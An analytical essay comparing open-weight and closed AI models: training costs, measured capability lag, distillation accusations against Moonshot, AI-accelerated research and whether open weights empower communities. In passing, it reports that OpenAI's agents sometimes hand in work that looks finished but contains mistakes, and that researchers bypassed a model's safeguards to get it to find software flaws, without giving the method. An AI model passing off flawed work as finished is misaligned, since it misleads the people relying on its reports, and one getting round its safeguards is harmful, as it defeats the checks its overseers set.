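The most ambitious current project is Marin, which began at Stanford University and is now part of the nonprofit Open Athena. Its latest model has 535 billion weights but uses only 23 billion of them for each token, so training it takes much less computing than its size suggests. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the model finished pre-training on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (Huxiu, 2026) gives the planned computing as about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is close to the figure for Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, so in computing power Marin is roughly a year behind the leading Chinese developers and much further behind the closed laboratories.

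Marin publishes its work while it is still in progress. Anyone could follow the training, read the discussions and see the failed experiments. Before the main run, the team trained four smaller models, with up to 27.7 billion weights, using about 1 per cent of the computing. They noticed unusually large gradients, a problem that might have been expensive to discover later, and added a correction. They also announced in advance how well the finished model should predict text. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that an earlier Marin model came within 1 per cent of such a forecast. Marin also benefits from volunteers' discoveries. Its training method builds on Muon, which came out of the nanoGPT speedrun.

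Marin trained its new model on 11 Nvidia systems with 72 GPUs each for about three months, or around 1.7 million GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $7 million. The project has grown from one full-time employee to ten. It is too early to say how good the model is, because it still needs post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant.

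Marin did not have to find that sum, because the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the computing, as Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced. Marin and Ai2 can work without waiting for Alibaba or Moonshot to release a model, but both have relied on large donations from Nvidia or its chief executive's foundation. If the donations stopped, other groups could still use the published data, code and lessons to repeat the training, provided they could get the chips.

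## Speed compared with the closed laboratories

Pooled and public training runs are a year or more behind the leading companies. The best open-weight models are much closer to the best closed ones because well-funded companies train them, and Mozilla has published figures in which open models improve faster. Whether open development is fast depends on what people mean by speed. One developer may reach a new capability first while another improves faster, and outsiders may be quickest to adapt a finished model to new uses.

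### Who reaches a new capability first

Closed models nearly always reach a given level of performance before open ones do. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, the lag is the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high to the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out.

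| Open-weight model | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 |

A model's lag is shortest on the day of its release and then grows by one day each day. By 3 December, when the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368 points, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3 would have gone from 95 days behind in late July to about 195 by early November, when K3.1 Pro replaced it. The average lag over every day from K3's release to 3 December is about 130 days. It would be lower if another open model overtook K3 before K3.1 Pro replaced it.

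Epoch AI also found an average lag of four months, using the ECI, its own index combining many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model had not been clearly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the closed model as clearly better if the open model came out ahead in fewer than 5 per cent of the recalculations. This rule favours open models, because one can pass it and still probably be worse. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

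Epoch AI gives two reasons why even its own figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Closed laboratories also keep some of their best models to themselves.

Mozilla estimated the lag at 4.4 months using a different method and METR's data on models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The three estimates agree, which is reassuring, but they are all averages over many skills, and the lag varies a lot from one skill to another.

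In September Kimi K3 led a ranking of website and interface code in which developers vote without knowing which model wrote the code. In professional work graded by experts, it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points. If those ratings work as they do in chess, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 per cent of the time. The gap was larger in a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 per cent.

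Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in reading photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The British government's AI institute put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

People who run models on their own equipment are further behind. In Mozilla's September figures, which Tom's Hardware summarises, the best open model that fitted on a single server scored 10 points below the top closed model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best for a single GPU scored 23 points below. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Most hobbyists therefore use models that are closer to a year behind than three months.

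### The trouble with comparing models across years

SemiAnalysis objects to measuring the lag over several years with one set of tests. People design a benchmark to distinguish between the models of their own time. Developers then work on it until nearly every model scores close to the maximum, and it can no longer distinguish between them. Old models all fail a hard new test, so it can't distinguish between them either.

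How far DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, lagged behind closed models depends on the index used. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which V3 is level with Claude 3 Opus. That puts V3 9.8 months behind, the longest lag among the leading open models. On Epoch AI's index, V3 scores slightly above the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released a month earlier.

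SemiAnalysis divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and uses different tests for each. It ran most of the tests itself, running the open models on the software and hardware in use when those models were released. It found that in each era a closed laboratory takes the lead with a new method, which rivals then work out and copy. In each new era, open models caught up with the first closed model in about half the time it had taken in the previous era.

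This avoids comparing Llama 2 with Kimi on a test designed for neither. However, someone has to choose when each era begins and which models represent it, and SemiAnalysis admits that the choice of models is subjective. Three eras also give only two halvings, which is very little evidence for a forecast.

In mid-2026, the company Doubleword fitted a straight line to the lag since summer 2024, when it had begun to shrink. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended the line, which reached zero around 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

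### Who improves faster

Mozilla's figures suggest that open models' lag behind closed ones is shrinking. A constant lag would mean that both were improving equally fast, but Mozilla estimates that the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5. It puts the lag at 4.4 months, which is 0.8 of the closed models' doubling time, so closed models can currently handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Open models gain 0.256 doublings a month and closed ones 0.182. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months and then move ahead.

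Mozilla's estimate of 5.5 months for closed models looks out of date. In January METR (2026) revised its tasks and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months. Its figure before the revision was 165 days, much closer to Mozilla's. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a newer METR measurement by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months for AI overall. Because the leading models are closed, this is the better guide to the pace of closed development. At that pace, closed models gain 0.278 doublings a month, slightly more than Mozilla's estimate for open ones, so the gap would slowly widen.

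That comparison is not fair either, because the two figures come from different tasks and different periods. Open models might also look faster on METR's newer tasks. A fair comparison would test both groups on the same tasks with the same method.

The measurements are also noisy. Mozilla uses a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for this model runs from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so little was left to show where its limit was. The interval spans nearly four doublings, while the difference between open and closed models in Mozilla's figures is less than one doubling.

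The lag between open and closed models is probably better evidence, and it shows no steady trend. By yaroslavvb's measure, it fell from 9.8 months to 3.4 in June 2026. Epoch AI found a slight increase, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. In Raschka's list, Llama 3.1 was about as close to the frontier in 2024 as Kimi K3.1 Pro was in November 2026. Open and closed models have probably improved at about the same rate for two years, though the lag changes sharply whenever someone releases a major model.

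### What a few months are worth

How much a lag matters depends on how fast the leaders are moving. If the time horizon of closed models doubles every D months, and an open model is L months behind, then

closed time horizon ÷ open time horizon = 2^(L/D)

An open model that is one doubling time behind can handle tasks half as long as the leading model can. With a lag of three months and METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the leading model's tasks are 2 to the power of 0.83, or about 1.8, times as long. Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons of up to 27 hours among public models, so an open model three months behind would manage about 15 hours. With Ergo's lag of 177 days, the ratio is about 3.1 and the open model would manage just under nine hours.

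Mozilla reports that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. At Mozilla's own doubling time, that lag means closed models are ahead by a factor of 1.74 in capability, but at METR's faster doubling time the factor is 2.3. If progress speeds up and the lag stays the same, the capability gap will widen.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, here the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. Epoch AI's average gap of eight points between open and closed models would then be 1.6 doublings, or about a threefold difference in time horizon. This rough conversion fits Epoch AI's stricter estimate of a six-month lag better than its headline figure of four months.

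Naam's main argument is that these hours mean little in practice. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while real work is messier. Using data Google and OpenAI published about their staff's use of AI, Naam calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on research tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. An estimate based on benchmarks is 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

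Epoch AI's finding about private tests suggests that messy work may shorten open models' time horizons proportionally more than those of closed models. If so, the ratio between them would grow, and a company choosing a model for real work would notice a larger difference than the public scores imply.

### Adapting a model to new uses

Open development ought to have its clearest advantage after a model's release, when thousands of people can start changing it at once. No one seems to have measured this systematically. A researcher could use upload dates on Hugging Face to find how long each model's first quantised copy or first fine-tuned version took to appear. Doing the same for closed models would be harder, because most products built on them leave no public record.

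Evidence from individual cases is mixed. Ergo was ready to run on its first day, but Amazon had done the preparation. Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 July. Until then, outsiders could use K3 only through Moonshot, as they would a closed model, and demand was so high that the company ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new users. Publishing the weights can shorten such a delay because other hosts can then serve the model too.

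Mozilla's survey of developers comes closest to a general comparison. Developers who used open models applied them to an average of 5.1 kinds of task, compared with 4.6 for closed models. However, open models were put into regular use 12 percentage points less often. Mozilla attributes this to the tools around the models. Asked about obstacles to using open models, 27 per cent of developers named the cost of computing, 24 per cent maintenance and 23 per cent the difficulty of deployment. Only 17 per cent said the models were not good enough.

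These figures measure how widely people use the models and how often they finish, not how long they take. Still, they suggest that open models are easy to try in many ways but slow to turn into dependable products. The owner of a closed model handles the hardware and updates, so a developer who needs only instructions and tools can start building within minutes of its release. Open weights save time mainly when the model itself has to change, such as to run on a small device or handle a language its makers neglected.

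### Distillation and the speed of catching up

A lag of three months is good news for people who want to download strong models, but it is weak evidence that distributed iteration is fast, because the published estimates of lag compare companies with other companies.

Some companies that publish open models may also owe part of their speed to the closed laboratories they are trying to catch up with. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* gives Anthropic's estimate of over 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million exchanges. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, attributes more than 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and reports that they targeted skills such as coding,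 reasoning and tool use.

The US government made a more specific charge on 22 July, six days after Moonshot presented Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said the United States had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He said Moonshot had an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also alleged that Moonshot had obtained advanced Nvidia chips despite export controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said officials were finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones, as The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports. In September, three American security agencies repeated the charge in a joint advisory.

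Moonshot had not responded publicly by 23 July but later denied the accusation, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026). The Chinese government has called similar earlier accusations groundless and credits domestic research and investment for the country's progress. Several researchers told the South China Morning Post that the evidence was missing, and some pointed to technical innovations in K3 itself (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, describes the charge as "asserted, and unshown".

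The public evidence of distillation is suggestive at best. A circulated screenshot showed K3 introducing itself as Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research found in a published statistical analysis that it did so in a significant share of its answers. Distillation could explain this, but so could training on ordinary web pages, which now contain a lot of text written by Claude.

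The timing makes it less likely that Fable was the main source of K3's abilities. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 appeared about five weeks before Moonshot presented K3, too little time to train a model of that size from scratch. But a developer can add another model's answers to the training data in the last stages, and Moonshot could have used older Claude models over a longer period.

The amount of text also limits what distillation could have achieved. If each of the 3.4 million exchanges Anthropic reported contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 3.4 billion. Marin's latest base model trained on 18 trillion tokens, over 5,000 times as many. The exchanges could have taught a model to plan a coding task or call a tool, but the developer would still have had to pay for pre-training and do it well.

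If the accusation is true, part of the short lag depends on access to closed models. A company that learns from Fable has to wait until Fable is available, so it can follow closely but will have trouble overtaking. Closed laboratories could then lengthen the lag by detecting more fake accounts. In April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about attempts to learn from their models this way. If the accusation is false, Moonshot's own research explains more of its speed, and these measures will have little effect on the lag.

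### Unreleased models and research done by AI

The public lag also leaves out models that the closed laboratories have not released. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and saw test scores for three internal models that outperformed every public model. If a laboratory uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, an open model that matches it three months after release is five months behind.

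Laboratories can use such models to build the next ones. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents completed research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users.

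OpenAI concludes that people remain central to its research. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that agents still have trouble planning experiments and sometimes hand in work that looks finished but contains mistakes. It also cautions that more research activity does not prove that science is progressing faster.

OpenAI's staff evidently find the agents valuable. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. In a survey, the median researcher was willing to give up 30 per cent of the team's computing power to keep the agents for three months. Volunteers use agents too, as the autoresearch projects showed, but very few could spend as much on them in a year as these researchers use in a day.

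In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on skills that are easy to test, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. It ruled out extra computing power as the explanation. It thought that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that these could not explain why it lasted.

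Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam offers other explanations for Anthropic's public record: the company was partly catching up with its rivals, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that rising spending and other inputs appear to account for much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

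If closed laboratories had doubled their pace and open developers had not, the lag should have grown quickly. Suppose open models were three months behind in October 2025, when Anthropic's scores began to rise faster. Over the next year, closed laboratories would have made 24 months' worth of progress at the old rate, and open developers 12. Because open models started three months behind, they would have ended the year at the level closed models passed four and a half months into it, a lag of seven and a half months.

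The public lag has grown much less than that. One possible reason is that Anthropic's acceleration does not extend to all the leading closed laboratories. Companies such as Moonshot may also have sped up by using AI in their own research, distilling closed models or copying published ideas. Or the acceleration may so far show mostly in unreleased models, in which case the lag will jump when the laboratories release them.

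Anthropic thinks that knowledge of its methods would help its rivals. It told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

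## The case that open AI empowers individuals and communities

Advocates who say that open AI empowers individuals and communities often have in mind users like a broadcaster that wants software to transcribe Māori, or a farmer with a sick crop and no phone signal. A lag of about four months behind closed models matters much less to these users than to a company choosing between the two best models on the market.

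### Ability, independence and say

Empowerment can mean that people can do more, that they depend less on others' permission, or that they have more say in how a technology develops. People can gain one of these without the others. A student who signs up for a free chatbot can do more, but the company can change the service or close the account. A programmer who moves from that chatbot to a weaker model on a laptop gives up some ability in return for independence, but has no more say over the next model than the student, who has none.

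*Democratising AI* (Seger and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four things that many companies and campaigners may mean when they say they want to "democratise" AI. Democratising use makes AI available to more people, and democratising development lets more people help build or adapt it. Democratising profits spreads the money made from AI more widely, and democratising governance gives more people influence over decisions about it.

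These goals can conflict. A company that publishes a model's weights lets more people use and develop it, but also decides which risks to take for everyone affected. Seger and colleagues argue that wider access is not the same as democracy, and that governance should take precedence when the goals conflict.

In Seger and colleagues' list, use corresponds to ability, and governance corresponds to having a say. Development involves both ability and independence, because people with open weights can change a model without asking permission. Profits fall outside the definition of empowerment, though money can buy ability. The list has no separate category for independence. A free closed chatbot does very well at widening use, even though its users depend completely on the company. Advocates of open models care most about this dependence, and Mozilla sums up its own strategy as making people "owners,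 not renters".

Their argument has three premises:

1. Open weights give people abilities they would otherwise lack.
2. Those abilities reach people whom the market neglects.
3. A provider cannot take away or alter what people hold themselves.

If all three premises are true, open models make many people more capable and independent. None of the premises is about whether people gain a say in decisions, so that needs a separate argument.

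### What open models save, and for whom

The first premise depends largely on price, because people can't use a service they can't afford. Three years ago, running a model as good as GPT-4 cost about $20 per million tokens. By July 2026 it cost about $0.40, according to the first edition of Mozilla's report, as summarised by Business Standard. Mozilla attributes much of this drop to open models, because Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek sharply reduced prices in 2024 and the rest of the market followed.

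Open models have plausibly lowered the price of using AI. Any company with enough GPUs can serve a model whose weights are public, so hosts of the same model have to compete on price. But chips and software also improved, and the closed laboratories would have competed with each other anyway, so nobody knows what GPT-4's abilities would cost today if Llama had never existed.

Prices of open models can also rise. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their earlier level, the first such increase that Mozilla found for an open model. Customers can then look for another host that offers the same model, instead of having to change models as they would with a closed one.

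Estimates of how much cheaper open models are vary a lot:

| Comparison | How many times as much the closed model costs |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and the best open model, two index points behind | About 3.3 |
| Closed and open models with broadly comparable output, per request | Nearly 6 |
| Krikorian's overall average | About 50 |

The first figure comes from the September edition of Mozilla's report and the second from the July edition. Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, gave the third in *Open it up*, an interview with Artifacts. An overall average probably exaggerates the saving, because many open models are small and do simpler work. Prices per token can also mislead, since some models use more tokens for the same job. Cost per completed test avoids this problem. Tom's Hardware reports that on a test of work in a computer terminal, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Claude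 Opus 4.7 for less than a fifth of the cost.

Several large companies have reported savings. Krikorian said that Pinterest saved $10 million in a single quarter by moving to open models. The payments company Stripe cut its costs for running models by 73 per cent when it served open models with vLLM, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026). Stripe now handles 50 million requests a day with a third of the GPUs it used before. That reduction would by itself save about 67 per cent, so most of Stripe's gain may have come from more efficient software, not from a cheaper model. vLLM is open-source software, so an open community still deserves credit, but the case provides little evidence about open weights.

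Mozilla estimates that businesses could save $24.8 billion a year by moving suitable work to cheaper open models. The total depends heavily on which work is suitable, and companies would have to spend some of the savings on staff to make the change. The savings would also go to businesses, so the estimate is only indirect evidence of benefits to individuals.

An individual may not save money by using open models. Krikorian told Artifacts that a $200 subscription to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can cover work that would cost about $6,000 at the company's per-token prices. If open models cost a sixth as much, the same work would cost about $1,000, five times the price of the subscription. At Krikorian's ratio of 50, it would cost $120, less than the subscription. Krikorian thinks that the closed laboratories are subsidising subscriptions to attract customers and will raise prices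 around the time they sell shares to the public. That is a reasonable guess, but for now some heavy users get a better deal from a closed laboratory.

### The cost of owning the hardware

People who run a model on their own computer pay for the machine and the electricity instead of for each token. Krikorian guesses that this becomes worthwhile between 10 million and 100 million tokens a month. The threshold depends mainly on what the buyer would otherwise use.

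Suppose an accounting team can either buy a $3,000 computer that runs a good enough model or use a closed model at $10 per million tokens. At 100 million tokens a month, the closed model costs $1,000 a month, so the computer pays for itself in three months. At 10 million tokens a month, it takes two and a half years. But the team could also rent an open model from a host for $0.40 per million tokens. Then 100 million tokens would cost $40 a month, and the computer would take more than six years to pay for itself, not counting electricity. At prices like these, most people who run a model at home are paying extra for privacy, independence or the pleasure of tinkering.

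Which models people can run depends on their hardware. Willison (2026) ran Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop in November. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up about 13.5 GB, which fits in a good laptop's memory. The compressed version of Inkling-Small, an open model from Thinking Machines, needs at least 180 GB and runs on a single Nvidia B300, a data-centre chip. For Kimi K3, vLLM's developers recommend at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and several machines for a service with many customers. Mozilla acknowledges that most people who have a copy of K3 can't run it.

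Critics can therefore argue that individuals cannot use the most publicized open models independently. Someone who rents K3 from a host gets its full ability but depends on a provider again. To avoid that dependence, they would have to run a small, much weaker model at home.

The existence of free closed services is an even stronger objection to the first premise. They require no special hardware or technical knowledge, and for ordinary questions they are probably better than any model a laptop can run. Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* concedes that closed systems are winning because they are easier to use. Krikorian told Artifacts that nobody had yet built a really good open alternative for ordinary consumers.

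So the first premise is right about people who need to work without an internet connection, keep their data on their own machines, or change the model itself, but not about people who only want a chatbot to answer questions or draft letters, who can already do that. The group with these special needs is not tiny. In Mozilla's survey, 28 per cent of the developers who chose open models gave privacy as the main reason, almost as many as the 30 per cent who named lower costs.

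### From trying a model to relying on it

The same survey is the best available evidence on whether developers turn open models into working products. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* gives the sample as 1,494 developers, while Mozilla's tables use about 1,410. All respondents were already adding AI to their applications, so the survey can't show how many people want to use AI but lack the skills.

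Among users of open models, 51 per cent had put them into production, meaning regular use in a real product, compared with 63 per cent of users of closed models. The gap is smaller among all developers surveyed, because 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones. About 40 per cent of all developers surveyed ran open models in production, and about 45 per cent ran closed ones.

The gap is widest in large companies. The production rate for closed models rises from 54 per cent in firms with 2 to 50 employees to 73 per cent in firms with more than 1,000, while the rate for open models rises only from 53 to 57 per cent. SlashData infers that companies cannot fix the problem with money or expertise, since large firms have more of both. Another possibility is that large firms buy finished services for important products and use open models mainly for experiments. Mozilla's July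 edition offers some support for this. It reports that AI projects reached production 67 per cent of the time when an established vendor helped, but only 33 per cent of the time when a firm built them alone. Those figures cover AI in general, so part of the difference between open and closed models may be a difference between buying and building.

One of Mozilla's results counts against its view that the tools, not the models, are to blame. Developers who had given up on open models were 12 percentage points more likely to complain of weak performance than those who had kept using them. That was the largest difference @IT lists, followed by trouble fitting the models into existing systems, at 11 points, and maintenance, at 10.

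Mozilla campaigns for open models, and Tom's Hardware notes that, according to TIME, Krikorian called the report partly advocacy. The estimates that help Mozilla's case, such as the $24.8 billion figure, therefore need the most caution. Mozilla had no obvious reason to exaggerate the production gap.

Going by the survey, a small firm is about as likely to get an open model into production as a closed one, and a product built on an open model does not depend on one supplier.

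### Māori speech, cassava leaves and medical advice

The second premise is that open AI reaches people whom companies have little reason to serve. The Māori language, te reo, for example, has almost no commercial market. Te Hiku Media, the broadcaster described earlier, is based in Kaitaia, a remote town with a high poverty rate. It wanted speech models to help revive the language, and no large company was likely to build them on terms the community would accept.

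Its volunteers recorded about seven and a half minutes of speech each, on average. Kostakis and Tympas write that Te Hiku then bought GPUs at half price and trained its own model locally with open-source tools. The free software spared a small organisation from having to write or buy training programs. But Te Hiku most needed thousands of recordings from people who trusted it with their voices, and it could not have downloaded those.

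In this account, Te Hiku had no finished model to adapt. The project is therefore good evidence that open-source software and local control can empower a neglected community, but only weak evidence about open weights. A group starting today would probably find the work easier because it could fine-tune a public speech model, such as OpenAI's Whisper, instead of training one from scratch.

Krikorian's example from farming is a program that diagnoses diseases of cassava, a staple crop in East Africa. Farmers point a phone at a leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to store on the phone. A chatbot that runs on a remote server would not work where there is no signal, even if it were free.

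However, a company could sell the same phone program and keep the model's weights secret, and the farmer would still get a diagnosis. Openness matters more to the people who make such tools. With open weights, a local university could retrain the model to recognise maize diseases, or maintain the program after the original team ran out of money.

The health case fits the second premise better. Researchers in Lausanne worked with the Red Cross on an open medical model, tuned it to the organisation's humanitarian guidelines, and were preparing clinical trials in Switzerland and Tanzania, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). With an open base model, researchers can put nearly all their money into the medical work. A hospital can also run the resulting model on its own computers, without sending patient records to another country.

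However, a doctor can paste the same guidelines into a closed chatbot and might get better answers from a stronger model. Only a trial could settle which approach helps patients more, and the trials were still in preparation. So far, the project has shown that a university and a charity can make a specialised medical model, but not that the model improves patients' health.

Krikorian chose these cases because they support the argument. Nobody seems to have counted the communities that tried something similar and gave up, so the cases can't show how often open AI helps people the market neglects.

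Mozilla's survey offers some evidence about regional differences, though none of the eight regions in its breakdown is in Africa. Open models were most widespread in Greater China and the rest of East Asia, where 89 per cent of the developers surveyed used them, but these are hardly neglected markets. In North America, 21 per cent of developers said they had no major challenges with open models, compared with 5 per cent in South Asia and 4 per cent in South America. Developers in South Asia were almost twice as likely as those in North America to cite a lack of specialist support (31 per cent against 16 per cent). Surprisingly, developers in all three regions complained about the cost of computing at similar rates.

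Open models evidently reach developers in poorer regions, but those developers have more trouble with them. Free weights are less useful to someone with no one nearby who can help install them. The companies that train base models also decide which languages to include, and they have the same commercial reasons as anyone else to concentrate on widely spoken ones. Public projects can include more languages, as Apertus did with over 1,000.

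### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

The third premise got an unusually clear test in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave selected cyber defence partners Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody that day. Its other models stayed available.

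The government was worried about a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that several, including Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Because Kimi is an open-weight model, people who already had a copy could have kept using it even if the government had wanted to withdraw it too.

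The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When it flags a request, the user gets a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Within three weeks, customers had seen a provider both remove a model and alter it.

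They have no guarantee that it won't happen again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch". AI Village, a group of security researchers, accepted that states may regulate their companies but helped draft an open letter asking the government to reconsider. *On Fable and Export Controls* (AI Village, 2026) reproduces the group's protest.

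Mozilla uses the episode to argue that organisations take a real risk when they rely on a closed model they don't control. That is true, but the damage in this case was probably small. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few firms had time to build anything important on it, and they could go back to the models they had used the week before. Suddenly withdrawing a model that hospitals had relied on for a year would be much more serious, and the June case shows how quickly that could happen.

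Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, explains that a provider can cut people off because it has a contract with them and controls the service, not because of anything in the model. Someone who runs a downloaded copy needs neither the contract nor the service. At least eight jurisdictions have restricted hosted AI services, and @IT reports that companies have responded by banning staff from the services while running the same models' weights on their own computers.

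### Limits on what a copy protects

A downloaded copy of a model protects people from their supplier much better than from their own government, which can still ban its use. If the White House had imposed the ban it hinted at in July, American companies would have had to stop using Chinese models or break the law, even though the files on their computers would still have worked.

People who rent an open model from a host have only partial protection. The host can withdraw the model or change how it runs, as a closed provider can. They can then move to another host or, with enough money, buy hardware to run it themselves. Moving takes time, but the model stays the same, so they do not have to rewrite and retest everything around it.

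A copy of a model also becomes less valuable each year because the field moves fast, and the third premise is only that people keep what they have. A copy of Kimi K3 will be able to do the same things in 2028 as on the day of the model's release, but its owner's competitors will probably have much better models by then. The owner also has to find and fix security problems, which a closed provider does for its customers.

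The weights alone also don't determine what a user sees. Krikorian complained to Artifacts that some chatbots answer requests for shopping advice with a sponsored link. A reader replied that the sponsorship almost never lies in the weights. It usually comes from the chatbot's hidden instructions or from the software that looks up and ranks products, and companies publish neither with the weights. People who run their own model avoid the advertisement only because they also control the instructions and software around it.

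The reader added that in regulated industries the weights have a version number, but anyone with access can change the instructions at any time. An organisation that wants its system to stay the same has to keep control of all of it, including the instructions.

A user's conversation history can also tie them to one company. Someone who switches to Claude after a week of using ChatGPT has to start again, because OpenAI holds the record of earlier conversations. Krikorian thinks companies will use this memory to keep people from leaving. People who store their history on their own machine can switch models more easily, even if some of those models are closed.

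### Money and a say in the next model

Open models have done little to spread profits, at least among the people who make them. On one marketplace, OpenRouter, they earned about 4 per cent of the revenue between May and September 2025 while accounting for about a fifth of the activity. Krikorian overstates this evidence in writing that open models do about a third of the world's AI work for 4 per cent of the money. The figures cover only OpenRouter, and open models reached a third of the activity there only later in the year.

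Open models earn little revenue partly because their prices are low, so users keep most of the benefit. In that sense, open models spread the value of AI widely. But Mozilla worries that too little of the money returns to the people who build the models. The volunteers who compress and test them mostly earn nothing for this work, and a company that can't recover the cost of pre-training may stop publishing its weights.

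Open weights give people a say over their own version of a model. They can train it to be more or less cautious, or to write in their own dialect. But they get no say in what the company trains next, and publishing more information would not give them one. Baack points out in *What should open source AI aspire to be?* that even open projects rely on tools that large companies developed or own, such as Meta's PyTorch and Microsoft's GitHub. Meta has encouraged this because it can easily build outside improvements that work with PyTorch into its own products. Kostakis and Tympas similarly complain that Linux volunteers hoped to level the playing field but ended up building software that underlies the largest technology companies.

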